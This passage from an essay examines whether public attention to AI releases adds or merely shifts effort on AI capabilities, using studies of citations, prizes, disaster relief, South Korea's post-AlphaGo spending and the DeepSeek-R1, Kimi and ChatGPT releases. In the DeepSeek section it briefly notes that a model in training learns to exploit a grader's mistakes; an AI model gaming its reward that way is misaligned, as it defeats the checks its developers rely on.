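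If AI releases behave even roughly like this, nobody can predict from a release's content alone how much attention it will get. A team deciding whether to publish would have to consider a range of outcomes, including a small chance of a very large one. Judging in hindsight is also difficult, because once a release is famous, it's easy to find reasons why only that release could have done it. Visitors to the world where "Lockdown" came first could no doubt have found reasons for its success too.

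Every world had its hits, though. If the researchers had removed "Lockdown" from the world where it won, its listeners would probably have downloaded other songs and made one of those the winner, even if it sounded nothing like "Lockdown". Likewise, an AI release can be an irreplaceable hit even when the attention it attracts is much easier to replace.

### The newspaper strike

So far the attention has come from other researchers, inventors or listeners. The claimed exception is mostly about publicity, whose effect is hard to measure because journalists choose what to cover. If scientists often cite a study that was in the newspaper, the coverage may have drawn them to it, or the journalists may have been good at spotting important work.

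*Importance of the Lay Press in the Transmission of Medical Knowledge to the Scientific Community* (Phillips et al., 1991) compared *New England Journal of Medicine* articles that the *New York Times* had covered with similar articles that it hadn't. The covered articles received 72.8 per cent more scientific citations in the first year after publication, and they kept some advantage in each of the ten years studied. A strike at the *Times* in 1978 helped show whether the coverage caused this advantage or the newspaper had picked articles that would have been cited more anyway. During the strike, the *Times* prepared editions but didn't distribute them, and the articles it covered in those editions received no more citations than the articles it didn't cover.

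In 1978 a strike stopped the *Times* from reaching its readers for 12 weeks. Its staff still prepared an edition for the record, with stories about the medical articles they would normally have covered. According to UC San Diego's account of the research, this let Phillips and colleagues see which articles the journalists considered worth covering while the public couldn't read about them. If the journalists' good judgment alone explained why covered articles usually did better, these articles should still have done better than the rest. They did no better, which suggests that the usual advantage came from the publicity.

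The study has a small sample, twelve weeks of one newspaper, and covers medicine several decades ago, but it's a rare case where publicity disappeared for reasons unrelated to the research. The effect is also surprisingly large, given that these were specialists who could have read the articles in the journal itself. The National Association of Science Writers' *Research on Reporting* suggests that scientists treat coverage in a prestigious newspaper as a sign that research is important, even in their own specialties.

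Missing publicity does seem to be a real loss for a single article, because the *Times* had no reason to go back and cover old studies when the strike ended. But we don't know whether medical research as a whole got less attention. Scientists who would have cited an article covered in the *Times* may have cited a different one from the same journal. Premise 4 is partly about this wider total. An AI lab that wants to know whether its announcement will speed up the field needs to know how much effort goes into AI altogether, which citations to one paper don't measure.

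### From citations to money

Most of this evidence measures who gets the credit, and credit can shift without anyone changing what they do. X-Ceptor's inventors could have cited Rockefeller's paper instead of Millennium's and patented the same treatment. Rockefeller would have gained a citation, but medical progress would have been no faster. With AI, we want to know whether attention led anyone to train a bigger model or start a company. A researcher who reads a paper and leaves a job to join an AI lab may never cite anything, and an investor who funds the lab won't either.

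Patent citations have further problems as a measure of attention. Bikard and Marx interviewed inventors and found that they cited whatever came to mind when they applied. American patent rules also don't require inventors to cite a second paper that discloses the same thing as one they have already cited. A missing citation may therefore mean that the inventors had never seen the paper, or that they knew it well but had already cited the other one.

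A scientist can also cite two papers almost as easily as one, which helps to explain why second teams keep such a large share of citations. An investor with a fixed amount of money can't give all of it to two companies, and an engineer usually has one full-time job. The second AI company to announce something could therefore do much worse with investors than the second team does with citations. But it could also do better, because an investor who missed the first company may be looking for a similar one. The 44 per cent share that losing teams get in the protein races shouldn't be used in an estimate about AI investment as if it measured the same thing.

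A study of disaster relief is more useful for understanding how attention affects money. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) looked at about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002 to find out whether television coverage made the US government more likely to send help. Bigger disasters get both more coverage and more help, so comparing disasters that were in the news with ones that weren't would have proved little.

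Eisensee and Strömberg used the other news of the day to test whether coverage of a disaster affects how much help the government sends. The Olympic Games take up a lot of time on television but have nothing to do with how badly the victims of an earthquake need help. They also measured how busy each day's news was by counting the minutes that American news broadcasts gave to their top three stories. If the government sent less help when the news was busy, a lack of coverage was the likely reason.

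To have the same chance of relief, a disaster on the busiest news days needed six times as many casualties as one on the quietest days, and a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many as one on an ordinary day. So attention can affect where relief money goes, and a badly timed disaster can miss out on it even when the need is just as great.

However, governments have to decide on emergency relief quickly, and a disaster that is overlooked at first may not get attention later. AI companies usually have more time. A company that gets no coverage in January can make another announcement in June, and an investor who ignored AI one year can still invest the next. So the disaster study probably makes missed attention look more permanent than it would be for AI, except where a decision has a deadline, such as a budget vote.

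It also shows why the replacement for a missing AI story might have nothing to do with AI. A news broadcast has a fixed length, so if one story drops out, another fills its time. Without the Olympics, more airtime would have gone to earthquakes and floods. If a big AI launch had never happened, some of its coverage might have gone to another AI company and some to an election or a football tournament. Only the AI coverage would count towards the make-up share.

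## Whether attention adds effort or only moves it

Premise 3 is that attention causes further effort on AI capabilities. A release that makes the news can lead investors to put in money, people to enter the field, rival companies to change their plans and governments to start programmes. But each of these can also take effort away from other AI work, so total effort may rise by much less than it seems to.

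Suppose investors fund a new AI company because of a famous release, and the company hires 20 engineers. If 15 of them come from other AI companies, the field has gained only 5. If those companies then hire 10 people from outside AI to fill the gaps, the field has gained 15. Similarly, the investors' money adds to the field's funding if it would otherwise have gone to a supermarket chain, but not if it would have gone to another AI company. The gain also depends on how long the effect lasts. If the 15 newcomers would have moved into AI two years later anyway, the release has added 30 years of work, much less than 15 whole careers.

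Moving effort within AI can still speed up progress if the effort goes to something that works better. A company that sees a competitor succeed may switch its researchers from a poor method to a good one and progress faster without hiring anyone. Google's and Microsoft's responses to ChatGPT are the best-known case of rivals changing their priorities. An estimate should therefore account for both growth in total effort and improvements in how it is used.

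### Topics that win prizes

A scientific prize draws attention to already published research without adding new findings. Its effects therefore come close to showing what attention does by itself, although some prizes also come with money.

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied what happens to a topic after someone known for working on it wins a prize. They took 405 prizes, which scientists had won about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and linked each winner to the topics on which they had published at least ten papers. They matched each of the resulting 11,539 topics with five others in the same discipline that were not associated with a prize but had grown in the same way in each of the previous ten years. They used six measures for the matching, including the number of papers, citations and new scientists.

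Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 40 per cent more papers than the matched ones and attracting 37 per cent more new scientists. They also had 47 per cent more of their discipline's most cited scientists working on them. The extra growth began in the year after the prize, and the gap was wider after ten years than after five. If publicity for an AI result works similarly, its effects could last long after the news coverage stops.

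But Jin and colleagues don't claim that the prizes caused this growth. Prize committees may pick topics that are about to take off, just as journalists may pick studies that scientists would have cited anyway. Matching topics by their past growth makes this less likely, but a committee of experts may know about a promising development that doesn't show up in the numbers yet. Nothing like the newspaper strike separated the effect of the publicity from the committee's judgement. About 40 per cent of the prizewinning topics also did not outgrow the topics they were matched with.

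The comparison also can't show how much of the growth was new effort. If two topics have 100 scientists each and ten move from the second to the first, the first becomes 22 per cent larger than the second, but the total is still 200.

Jin and colleagues found that 46 per cent of the people who joined the prizewinning topics were publishing for the first time, though they would presumably have started on another topic if not this one. The rest had been working on something else. New money doesn't seem to explain the growth. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large American funder of medical research, stayed flat after the prize in the 2,853 topics for which the team could check them. Unless money came from elsewhere, the extra work used budgets that would otherwise have supported other research.

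Whether attention accelerates AI capabilities depends on whether the researchers it attracts would otherwise have worked on AI, because a physicist who takes up AI adds to the field but someone who moves from one AI problem to another doesn't. In the prize study, the topics that grew most drew in people from a wider range of subjects than the matched topics did, which is a small reason to expect that some of these researchers would come from outside AI.

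### Neighbours who lose attention

Prizes can also reduce the attention that similar work gets. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018) studied 393 American biomedical scientists who won appointments at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, one of the highest honours for a mid-career scientist. For the main comparison, they used the related-articles feature of PubMed, a database of medical research, to find older papers by other people on nearly the same subjects as the winners' papers. They compared each of these with a paper on an unrelated subject from the same issue of the same journal.

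Citations to the two groups followed almost the same trend until the award. Afterwards, the neighbouring papers got about 7 per cent fewer citations a year than the others and never recovered. The loss was largest for recent papers on the subjects closest to the winner's, which makes it more likely that the award caused it.

Extra citations to the winners probably don't account for what their neighbours lost. *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014), an earlier study of the same award, found that the winners' own papers got only a small and short-lived boost, which The Scientist's *The HHMI Bump* gives as 12 per cent. Each winning paper had an average of 27 neighbours, so a boost of this size would have been unlikely to make up for their combined loss. When Reschke and colleagues added the winners' papers to the comparison, the result hardly changed, which means the neighbourhood as a whole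 had lost attention.

They suggest that other scientists kept their distance because they saw the subject as the winner's territory. After the award, papers that cited the neighbours tended to be on less similar subjects than before. Something like this could happen in AI. A start-up about to build a coding assistant might see a famous company release one and build something else instead. If the new project is also in AI, the release has redirected the start-up's effort without increasing it.

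This seems to contradict the study by Jin and colleagues, but they counted new papers and new people across a whole topic, whereas Reschke and colleagues counted citations to old papers in one small part of a field. A prize could bring more people into a topic while making them avoid the part where the winner works. The newcomers could also cite the winner and each other but ignore older papers close to the winner's work.

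Reschke and colleagues found the opposite effect in roughly the least noticed 20 to 30 per cent of fields, where neighbouring papers gained citations after the award. Their explanation is that people are unsure whether a new field is worth their time, and a prize helps to convince them. People don't need this convincing about a well-known field, so the competition for attention matters more there.

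They give the example of IBM, which drew many software companies into the personal computer business when it entered in 1981. IBM's name made the personal computer look like a safe bet. But IBM also gave those companies a machine to write software for, so attention wasn't the only cause. Many AI releases likewise excite developers and give them a new model to build on.

### South Korea after AlphaGo

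In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go in Seoul. Two days after the match ended, President Park Geun-hye held a meeting with AI and software experts, which HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* describes as hastily arranged. Park called AlphaGo a wake-up call, and the government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on the country's AI industry by 2020. Six large companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, had agreed to join a new research centre.

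A government can't prepare a five-year programme in two days, and much of this one was under way before the match. So it is a less clear case of attention causing new effort than it looks, though it is unusually easy to date.

The government had already commissioned a plan to make the country more competitive in AI. Oh, Yoon and colleagues delivered the plan, *Proposal on National Competitiveness Elevation and Business Innovation Plan for Artificial Intelligence* (2015), to the national science advisory council on 16 December 2015, after four months' work. On 15 March, two days before the announcement, ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reported that the science ministry was speeding up its work on AI. The ministry already expected to set up the research institute in the first half of the year.

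One of the smaller pledges may not have been new. *The AI economy*, an opinion piece in Korea JoongAng Daily, says that the science ministry promised 30 billion won for AI research after the match. But a newspaper had already reported in a headline on 28 January that the government would put 30 billion won into AI that year. The two figures could refer to different money, but it seems more likely that the ministry announced the same 30 billion twice.

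The best check on the 1 trillion won comes from Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at a state institute that evaluates science spending. Lee Dong-wook (2016), in *A Study on Setting Investment Priorities in Intelligent Information*, added up what the government was already spending on AI and related fields. It came to 135.2 billion won in 2016. He then projected this spending forward to 2020:

| | Billion won, 2016–2020 |
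|---|---|
| Spending that Lee expected from existing trends | 744 |
| Extra money needed to reach the pledge | 256 |
| Total pledge | 1,000 |

So only about a quarter of the pledge was new money, and the government would probably have spent the rest anyway. Lee also describes fierce competition for the research money, mainly among ministries and companies, and mentions reports of existing projects with a new AI "skin". Some of the new money may have paid for work that had little to do with AI. On the other hand, the government announced a further AI project worth 768 billion won in August 2016, though it isn't clear how much of that was already part of the March pledge.

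Even 256 billion won is a large increase, about a third more than the government would have spent otherwise. But we can credit the match with all of it only if the government would never have added the money without AlphaGo. Other countries were making plans too. SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute, lists a Japanese AI council in April 2016, a Chinese three-year plan in May and an American research strategy in October. Unless the match prompted those as well, South Korea would soon have had other reasons to spend more. If it would have started a similar programme one year later, and we spread the extra money evenly over the five years, the match added about 51 billion won by 2020, or 5 per cent of the figure in the headlines.

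Some evidence suggests that the government would have waited much longer without the match. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the NZ Herald that people hadn't paid much attention to AI before the match, and that investing in it had since become a popular government catchphrase. This is one person's recollection, and it fits badly with the plan that the advisory council received in December 2015, though a plan doesn't guarantee funding. The match may have given officials who already wanted an AI programme the chance to get one approved.

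The match may have affected where the money went more than how much was spent. Of the 135.2 billion won in 2016, the government spent 47.6 billion on brain science and only 2.9 billion on machine learning, the approach behind AlphaGo. The experts Lee Dong-wook surveyed ranked machine learning as the most important of the core AI technologies, and he recommended it as one of the main uses for the extra money. Moving a tenth of the brain-science budget into machine learning would have more than doubled the machine-learning budget without any new money, but the sources here don't show whether the match persuaded officials to do so.

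Spending continued to grow after the excitement had passed. A year after the match, Korea Exposé reported that the government had put 20.2 billion won into public-private AI projects and planned to train 6,500 experts for new industries. The South Korean government's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set aside 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI in the following year, 50 per cent more than the year before. But by this time officials had other reasons to spend. OpenGov Asia's report on one of the later plans said the science ministry was worried about how far the country trailed China and the United States. The longer after March 2016 the spending came, the harder it is to attribute any of it to the Go match.

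### Room for more than one concern

If people have a fixed amount of attention for AI, a release that gets more of it must take it from other AI work. Critics made this argument about the dangers of AI in 2023. After OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, several open letters and public warnings made the idea that AI could cause human extinction much better known. The critics complained that this was distracting people from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and lost jobs.

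Most people who argued about whether attention to extinction risk had crowded out concern for AI's current harms offered no data. At the end of 2023, someone on an effective altruism forum looked for some and found little sign that it had. Searches for most organisations working on current harms were at least as common after that spring as before it. The Ford Foundation gave one of these organisations, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud and privacy at length.

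The forum analysis also used a simple statistical model of Google searches since January 2022. When interest in extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, but interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3. For most other subjects, the effect was too close to zero to tell.

This is weak evidence, as its author admits. The model allows for general interest in AI but assumes that nothing else moved interest in extinction risk and the other subjects together, which the author thinks is probably false. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so some of the 2023 money may have reflected earlier priorities. And there was at least one sign of crowding out. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions of risks were about subjects related to extinction risk, and only one was about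 threats to democracy, human rights and fairness.

Still, the analysis does show why we shouldn't assume that the total attention to AI is fixed. Attention to one AI subject can come from politics or sport, and someone who starts reading about AI because of one danger may go on to read about others. Similarly, someone who takes up capabilities research because of a chatbot may end up working on robots. If so, counting only the effort spent copying the original release would understate the effect of attention.

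Attention to AI as a whole was growing fast in 2023, so almost every subject within it could gain at once, and a subject that lost out may only have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. One more release may have a different effect once most of the people who could work on AI, or fund it, have decided whether to do so.

### When the money is already there

In 2016, an extra 256 billion won could increase a government's AI spending by a third. The same sum would hardly be noticeable now. BizHankook's *Government-led AI Bubble?* reports a later plan for South Korea to invest nearly 10 trillion won in AI in a single year, about 40 times as much. The two figures probably don't cover exactly the same things, but that can't explain such a large difference.

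Companies plan to spend far more. After their first-quarter earnings in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Not all of this is for AI, and much of the rest will go on running existing models for customers. But an extra $1 billion brought in by a burst of publicity would add only about 0.14 per cent to the total.

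The percentage increase in spending matters more than the number of dollars, because AI developers generally have to multiply their computing power to keep getting similar improvements. An extra billion therefore speeds up progress much less when they are already spending hundreds of billions. A single release is also less likely to tell investors something they don't know. In 2016, or even in 2022, it could persuade someone who had never seriously considered AI. By 2026 most large investors have considered it many times, and even AI that could match humans at almost everything is a common topic. Reschke and colleagues found that a prize helped everyone in obscure fields, but AI is now one of the least obscure fields.

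Publicity could still move large sums. If a striking release led the four companies to spend 1 per cent more, that would add over $7 billion, about nine times South Korea's entire 2016 pledge. Bad news could reduce spending by as much. So saturation is a reason to expect one more success to have a smaller proportional effect, but not to expect no effect.

Extra money may also add little computing power. Training a large model takes specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. If chip makers are already selling everything they can produce, a company with more money can outbid its rivals, but this raises the price and leaves the total amount of computing about the same. Electricity is similarly limited if a data centre has to wait for a grid connection. Higher prices do encourage suppliers to build more factories and power stations, but these take years to finish. Publicity in 2026 might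 therefore have much of its effect on computing power near the end of the decade, and by then some other event might have led people to build the same factories.

How much this limits the effect of attention depends on how severe the shortages are, and the shortages may not last. They also matter much less when attention changes how people use the chips they already have. If a widely noticed paper persuades several companies to switch to a training method that needs half as much computing power, they can train about twice as much on the same chips.

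## Two similar models on one day: DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

On 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies announced very similar ways of training an AI model to reason. DeepSeek released R1, and Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 just over an hour later (Zheng, 2025, *Chinese AI Firms Debut New LLMs to Rival OpenAI's Powerful O1*). Within a week, DeepSeek had the top free app in Apple's American store. Investors worried about its low costs had also wiped more off Nvidia's value in one day than any Wall Street company had ever lost, while Kimi k1.5 caused nothing comparable.

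This is the closest parallel in AI to the protein races. Whether it shows that ideas are replaceable and attention isn't depends on how similar the two releases were.

### The same method twice

Both companies wanted to match o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in writing, often at length, before it answers. OpenAI had not published the details of o1's training.

DeepSeek published its own method in a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took a language model it had already trained and gave it problems whose answers a simple program can check. In maths, the model had to give its final answer in a fixed format so the program could compare it with the correct one. In coding, the program ran the model's code against a set of tests. Training then made successful kinds of attempt more likely. Unlike RLHF, this method doesn't need people to rate the model's answers.

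For each problem, DeepSeek had the model write a group of answers and compared each one with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 answers out of 16 are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A common alternative is to train a second neural network, typically as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer should do. Comparing answers within a group makes that second network unnecessary.

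This kind of training alone raised the score of DeepSeek's experimental version, R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on the AIME, an American maths competition. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with thousands of readable worked examples and added further rounds of training afterwards.

Moonshot used a very similar method. According to The Decoder's *Chinese OpenAI o1 challenger Kimi k1.5 now available as free web version* (2025), the company began with worked examples, then used reinforcement learning that scored the model on its final answer and penalized overly long answers. The biggest difference was that k1.5 could also work with images.

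Both teams also did without two more complicated techniques, tree search and process reward models. Tree search explores many possible continuations of an argument, much as AlphaGo explored possible moves, and a process reward model grades every step of the reasoning. DeepSeek had tried both and found that text has far too many possible continuations to search well, and that a model in training learns to exploit a grader's mistakes. Moonshot said it had matched o1 without either.

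The two models' scores were close to each other and to o1's:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths), per cent | 79.8 | 77.5 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (maths problems), per cent | 97.3 | 96.2 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), percentile | 96.3 | 94 | 96.6 |

R1 was slightly ahead of k1.5 on all three, but each company tested its own model, and such small differences mean little. A later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* gives R1-Zero's AIME score as 77.9 instead of 71.0, a bigger change than any gap between R1 and k1.5.

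Neither company could have copied the other in an hour, but both already knew from o1 what was possible. An employee of another leading Chinese AI company told Zheng that both models generally followed o1's direction but might not use identical techniques.

If DeepSeek had not published its report, other developers would still have had the broad method that day. One hour out of 36 months gives a retained weight of about 0.004 per cent. The true figure must be higher, since Moonshot's report could not have replaced every detail in DeepSeek's, but it's hard to think of a clearer case for discounting an idea.

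DeepSeek also released the weights of R1 (the numbers that make up the trained model), so that anyone could run it, together with six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. A mid-sized model from another company scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly, and 72.6 per cent when DeepSeek trained it on those examples instead. Moonshot had not made its models available for download, so k1.5 was no substitute for this part of the release. But the weights and the smaller models are part of R1's technical content, and we shouldn't count their effects as effects of attention.

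### A week of unequal attention

The technology press covered both models at first. Zheng wrote about them side by side on 22 January, and Pandaily's *Kimi k1.5* presented Moonshot's model as the first from outside OpenAI to match the full version of o1. But on 21 January The Decoder had already introduced k1.5 as another Chinese reasoning model that followed R1, though R1 had come out only about an hour before it.

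DeepSeek then reached a much larger public through its free phone app. Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) estimated on 24 January that people had downloaded the app more than a million times. The app took first place in Apple's store on 26 January, and Economy Middle East put its total downloads at 2.6 million by the next morning. Gulf News' *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India* reported 16 million downloads in the app's first 18 days, compared with 9 million for ChatGPT. Sensor Tower (2025) put the figure at over 23 million in 19 days. These last two estimates are far apart, but both put DeepSeek well ahead of ChatGPT at the same age. We would need a count of Kimi's downloads over the same weeks to say how far ahead of Kimi it was.

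On that Monday, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large AI models, lost $593 billion of its market value. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025), in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, report that investors worried that a low-cost Chinese model threatened the dominant AI companies. The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff* says the loss was more than double the previous record. The chipmaker Broadcom fell 17.4 per cent and the Japanese investment company SoftBank 8.3 per cent. Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) puts the combined loss for companies exposed to AI at more than $1 trillion.

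DW reports that President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry. In South Korea, President Park had called AlphaGo a wake-up call too. Nusca (2025) devoted almost all of a Fortune newsletter to DeepSeek, explaining that it was "all anyone is talking about".

R1's technical report had been public for a week by then, so investors responding to the method could have sold their shares several days earlier. They sold on the day after the app reached first place, which suggests that publicity had a lot to do with it. Some of them may have needed a week to work out what R1 meant for chip sales. But the low training cost that alarmed people, about $5 million, was for V3, a model DeepSeek had released in 2024. That figure mattered much more once people were looking at it, which is the kind of effect Bostrom had in mind when he separated attention from data.

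All this shows that people noticed DeepSeek, but not that they put more effort into AI as a result. If anything, the fall in share prices was a reason to spend less on chips, since Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, link it to DeepSeek's claim that R1 could do advanced tasks without the most advanced ones. The large American technology companies nevertheless went on to plan much bigger budgets. Trump's remark was a call for more effort, which doesn't show that anyone's budget grew. The $593 billion figure therefore measures how much notice investors took, and it would be a mistake to include it in an estimate of capabilities acceleration.

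### What else was different

The second team in a protein race typically received 44 per cent of the pair's citations. Kimi k1.5 seems to have got a far smaller share of the public's attention, even though it was released only an hour after DeepSeek-R1. But the two releases also differed in several other ways that could affect attention, so this is not strong evidence that attention depends on luck or on the company's name.

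Open weights probably mattered to engineers. Jim Fan, a senior research manager at Nvidia, praised DeepSeek on the day of the release for giving away its models and explaining how it had trained them. Moonshot had also published a technical report, but nobody outside the company could download k1.5, study its weights or build a product on a copy of it.

R1 was also much cheaper to use than o1. Companies using R1 through DeepSeek's online service paid about $2.20 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $60 for o1. Together with the $5 million training figure, this gave journalists a simple story about a small budget beating a large one.

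People could try DeepSeek's app for free. Kimi's free web version was ready by 25 January and had begun to work in English, but people needed a Chinese or American phone number to sign up. By then DeepSeek's app had more than a million downloads.

Prior reputation is harder to judge. Moonshot wasn't obscure in China, where investors including Alibaba and Tencent had backed it at a valuation of $3.3 billion in 2024, but a Bloomberg columnist still called it little-known in November 2025. DeepSeek had a head start abroad because it had already released V3 as an open model and launched its app on 10 January.

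It isn't certain that people were excited about R1. Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) says that V3 powered the app, so the app might have become a hit without R1. The timing makes this less likely, since Economy Middle East reports that more than 80 per cent of the app's downloads up to 27 January came in the last seven days. If we apply that share to the total of 2.6 million, which comes from a different research firm, the app had at most about half a million downloads in the ten days before R1. R1 is the obvious candidate for what made the app much more popular around 20 January. Still, the public was responding to several things DeepSeek had done, not only to R1.

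These differences weaken that conclusion because they suggest that k1.5 was the wrong replacement to look at. It was a close substitute for R1's method, but a better substitute for R1's publicity would be the next model that was open, cheap, easy to try and about as good as the American ones, however it was trained.

We know roughly how little notice k1.5 got in a week when DeepSeek was getting so much attention. Even if the two models were perfectly matched, we wouldn't know how much notice k1.5 would have got without DeepSeek-R1.

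Without R1, reporters would still have had one Chinese model said to match o1, and it would surely have made some news. But k1.5 had no open weights for engineers to praise, and English speakers couldn't use it comfortably for several days. It would probably have received some of the attention that R1 did, but not most of it. This is a guess, and someone who thinks investors were ready to panic about any cheap Chinese model could reasonably guess higher.

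### The next DeepSeek moment

Even if k1.5 would not have taken R1's place, a later release might have. Since R1, journalists and analysts have called some later releases "DeepSeek moments", and several of the main candidates for that label have come from Moonshot.

In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, this time with open weights. K2 beat DeepSeek's V3 on several tests, although it was trained on only slightly more text. In Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert said the release ought to change Western expectations about Chinese AI. But he expected its effect to build much more slowly than R1's, for two reasons. R1 was the first model to show users its reasoning as it worked, which he thought explained why so many nontechnical people took it up, while K2 had no long chain of reasoning to show. The public had also already learned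 from DeepSeek that the final training run of a leading model could be cheap, so another low cost would surprise fewer people.

Lambert was writing within days of the release, so this was a forecast. He also warns against crediting a famous release with everything that follows it. OpenAI postponed an open model on the day K2 came out, and many people assumed K2 was the reason, but someone at OpenAI told Lambert that this was very likely untrue.

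Moonshot followed with K2 Thinking in November 2025. Thorbecke (2025), in *Are DeepSeek Moments the New Normal?*, says it went viral in tech circles and ranked second to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on one index of model ability. A partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures called it a turning point in AI. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which offered strong performance at very low prices but shook the markets less than the company had the year before.

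On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model yet. It cost $15 for a million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5, and Moonshot claimed that it performed competitively with Fable 5. Gordon (2026) reports in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that the next day shares in the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC fell 7 per cent and shares in SoftBank fell 9 per cent.

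SoftBank's fall was slightly bigger than the one in January 2025. But investors were already selling chip shares before K3 appeared, and Gordon says only that the launch seemed to make things worse. TSMC had just reported a 77 per cent rise in quarterly operating profit, so poor results don't explain its fall, but we can't tell how much of it was due to K3. Nvidia was down only 1.2 per cent by early afternoon in New York, compared with 17 per cent on the day of the DeepSeek panic. Z.ai, a Chinese developer with a competing model, lost almost 30 per cent. At least some of the attention to K3 seems to have hurt another AI developer, as we would expect if investors were partly moving money between AI companies.

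R1, K2, K2 Thinking, V4 and K3 were all widely noticed, and they came out over about 18 months, an average of four and a half months apart. Only two of the five came with a sharp fall in share prices, and those were a year and a half apart. Both counts depend on commentators who were looking for another DeepSeek, and they leave out American releases that might have had the same effect.

On either count, if a developer holds back a striking release, another will probably reach the public before long. The attention R1 drew therefore probably wouldn't have been lost for good. If R1 had never appeared, at least one other cheap, open Chinese model would very probably have made news by the middle of 2026.

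But frequent events don't necessarily replace each other. K3 would count as a replacement for R1 only if it would have been a bigger shock without R1, and we can't determine that from a list of dates and share prices.

Lambert's reasons for expecting a slower response to K2 are more helpful here. If K2 got less attention partly because people already knew that training could be cheap, then without R1, K2 would have surprised them. The attention R1 got for cheap training would have come six months later. But K2 had no visible reasoning, so the excitement about that feature would have had to wait for another model. The make-up share is therefore above zero and below 100 per cent, as in the protein races, though there is no good way to estimate it.

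K3 fits this explanation fairly well. Many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had not expected a Chinese company to come so close to the best American models for another six months. Investors were already used to cheap Chinese models, but perhaps not to how quickly those models were catching up. If surprise moves markets, a missing release leaves people's expectations wrong for longer, so the next release corrects them by more. Christiano's overhang argument has the same structure, but it concerns research effort rather than share prices.

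However, removing R1 might also have changed later releases. Moonshot published only a report in January 2025, watched DeepSeek become famous with an open model, and released K2 with open weights six months later. It may have planned to do so all along. But if it was copying what had worked for DeepSeek, without R1 there might have been no open K2 in July to take R1's place.

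## The dispute over ChatGPT's release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two months later, in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka and Christiano argued about how much it had sped up AI. They discussed whether RLHF was replaceable and whether the excitement over ChatGPT was. On the second question both gave numbers, which hardly anyone else in these disputes has done.

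### Ten billion dollars

Habryka's best guess was that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities research. He thought it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He counted the $10 billion on top of whatever GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had already brought in.

Christiano was willing to believe that the release was a really destructive decision, but he objected to how its effects were being counted. He argued that ChatGPT made such an impression because people had badly underestimated what language models could do. That gap between perception and ability "was going to get closed sooner or later", probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 if not before. He thought it more reasonable to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

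These two ways of counting can give very different answers. Suppose ChatGPT led to an extra $10 billion of spending a year, and GPT-4 would have had the same effect when it came out three and a half months later. ChatGPT is then responsible for three and a half months of extra spending, or about $2.9 billion. At full weight, it would be credited with $10 billion after one year and $20 billion after two.

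Christiano thought ChatGPT had gone viral partly because OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary people, while its earlier models were mainly for developers. He also said it was much easier to try. Another commenter thought that a free, convenient chat page explained most of the hype, and that journalists and investors would have been about as excited by a chatbot built with cruder methods.

Text-davinci-003 gives some support to this. OpenAI had released that model to developers a few days before ChatGPT, and one commenter found the two roughly equal in quality. Few people outside the field noticed text-davinci-003, while ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January, according to analysts at the bank UBS. If the models were about equally good, most of the difference in attention came from how OpenAI presented them.

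That supports premise 2, but it also makes ChatGPT look easier to replace. Any company with a good enough model could have put it on a free web page. Habryka's answer was that nobody had. He pointed to the long wait between GPT-3 and ChatGPT as evidence that ChatGPT's success wasn't bound to happen. (He put the wait at a year and a half. It was nearly two and a half years, which helps his case.)

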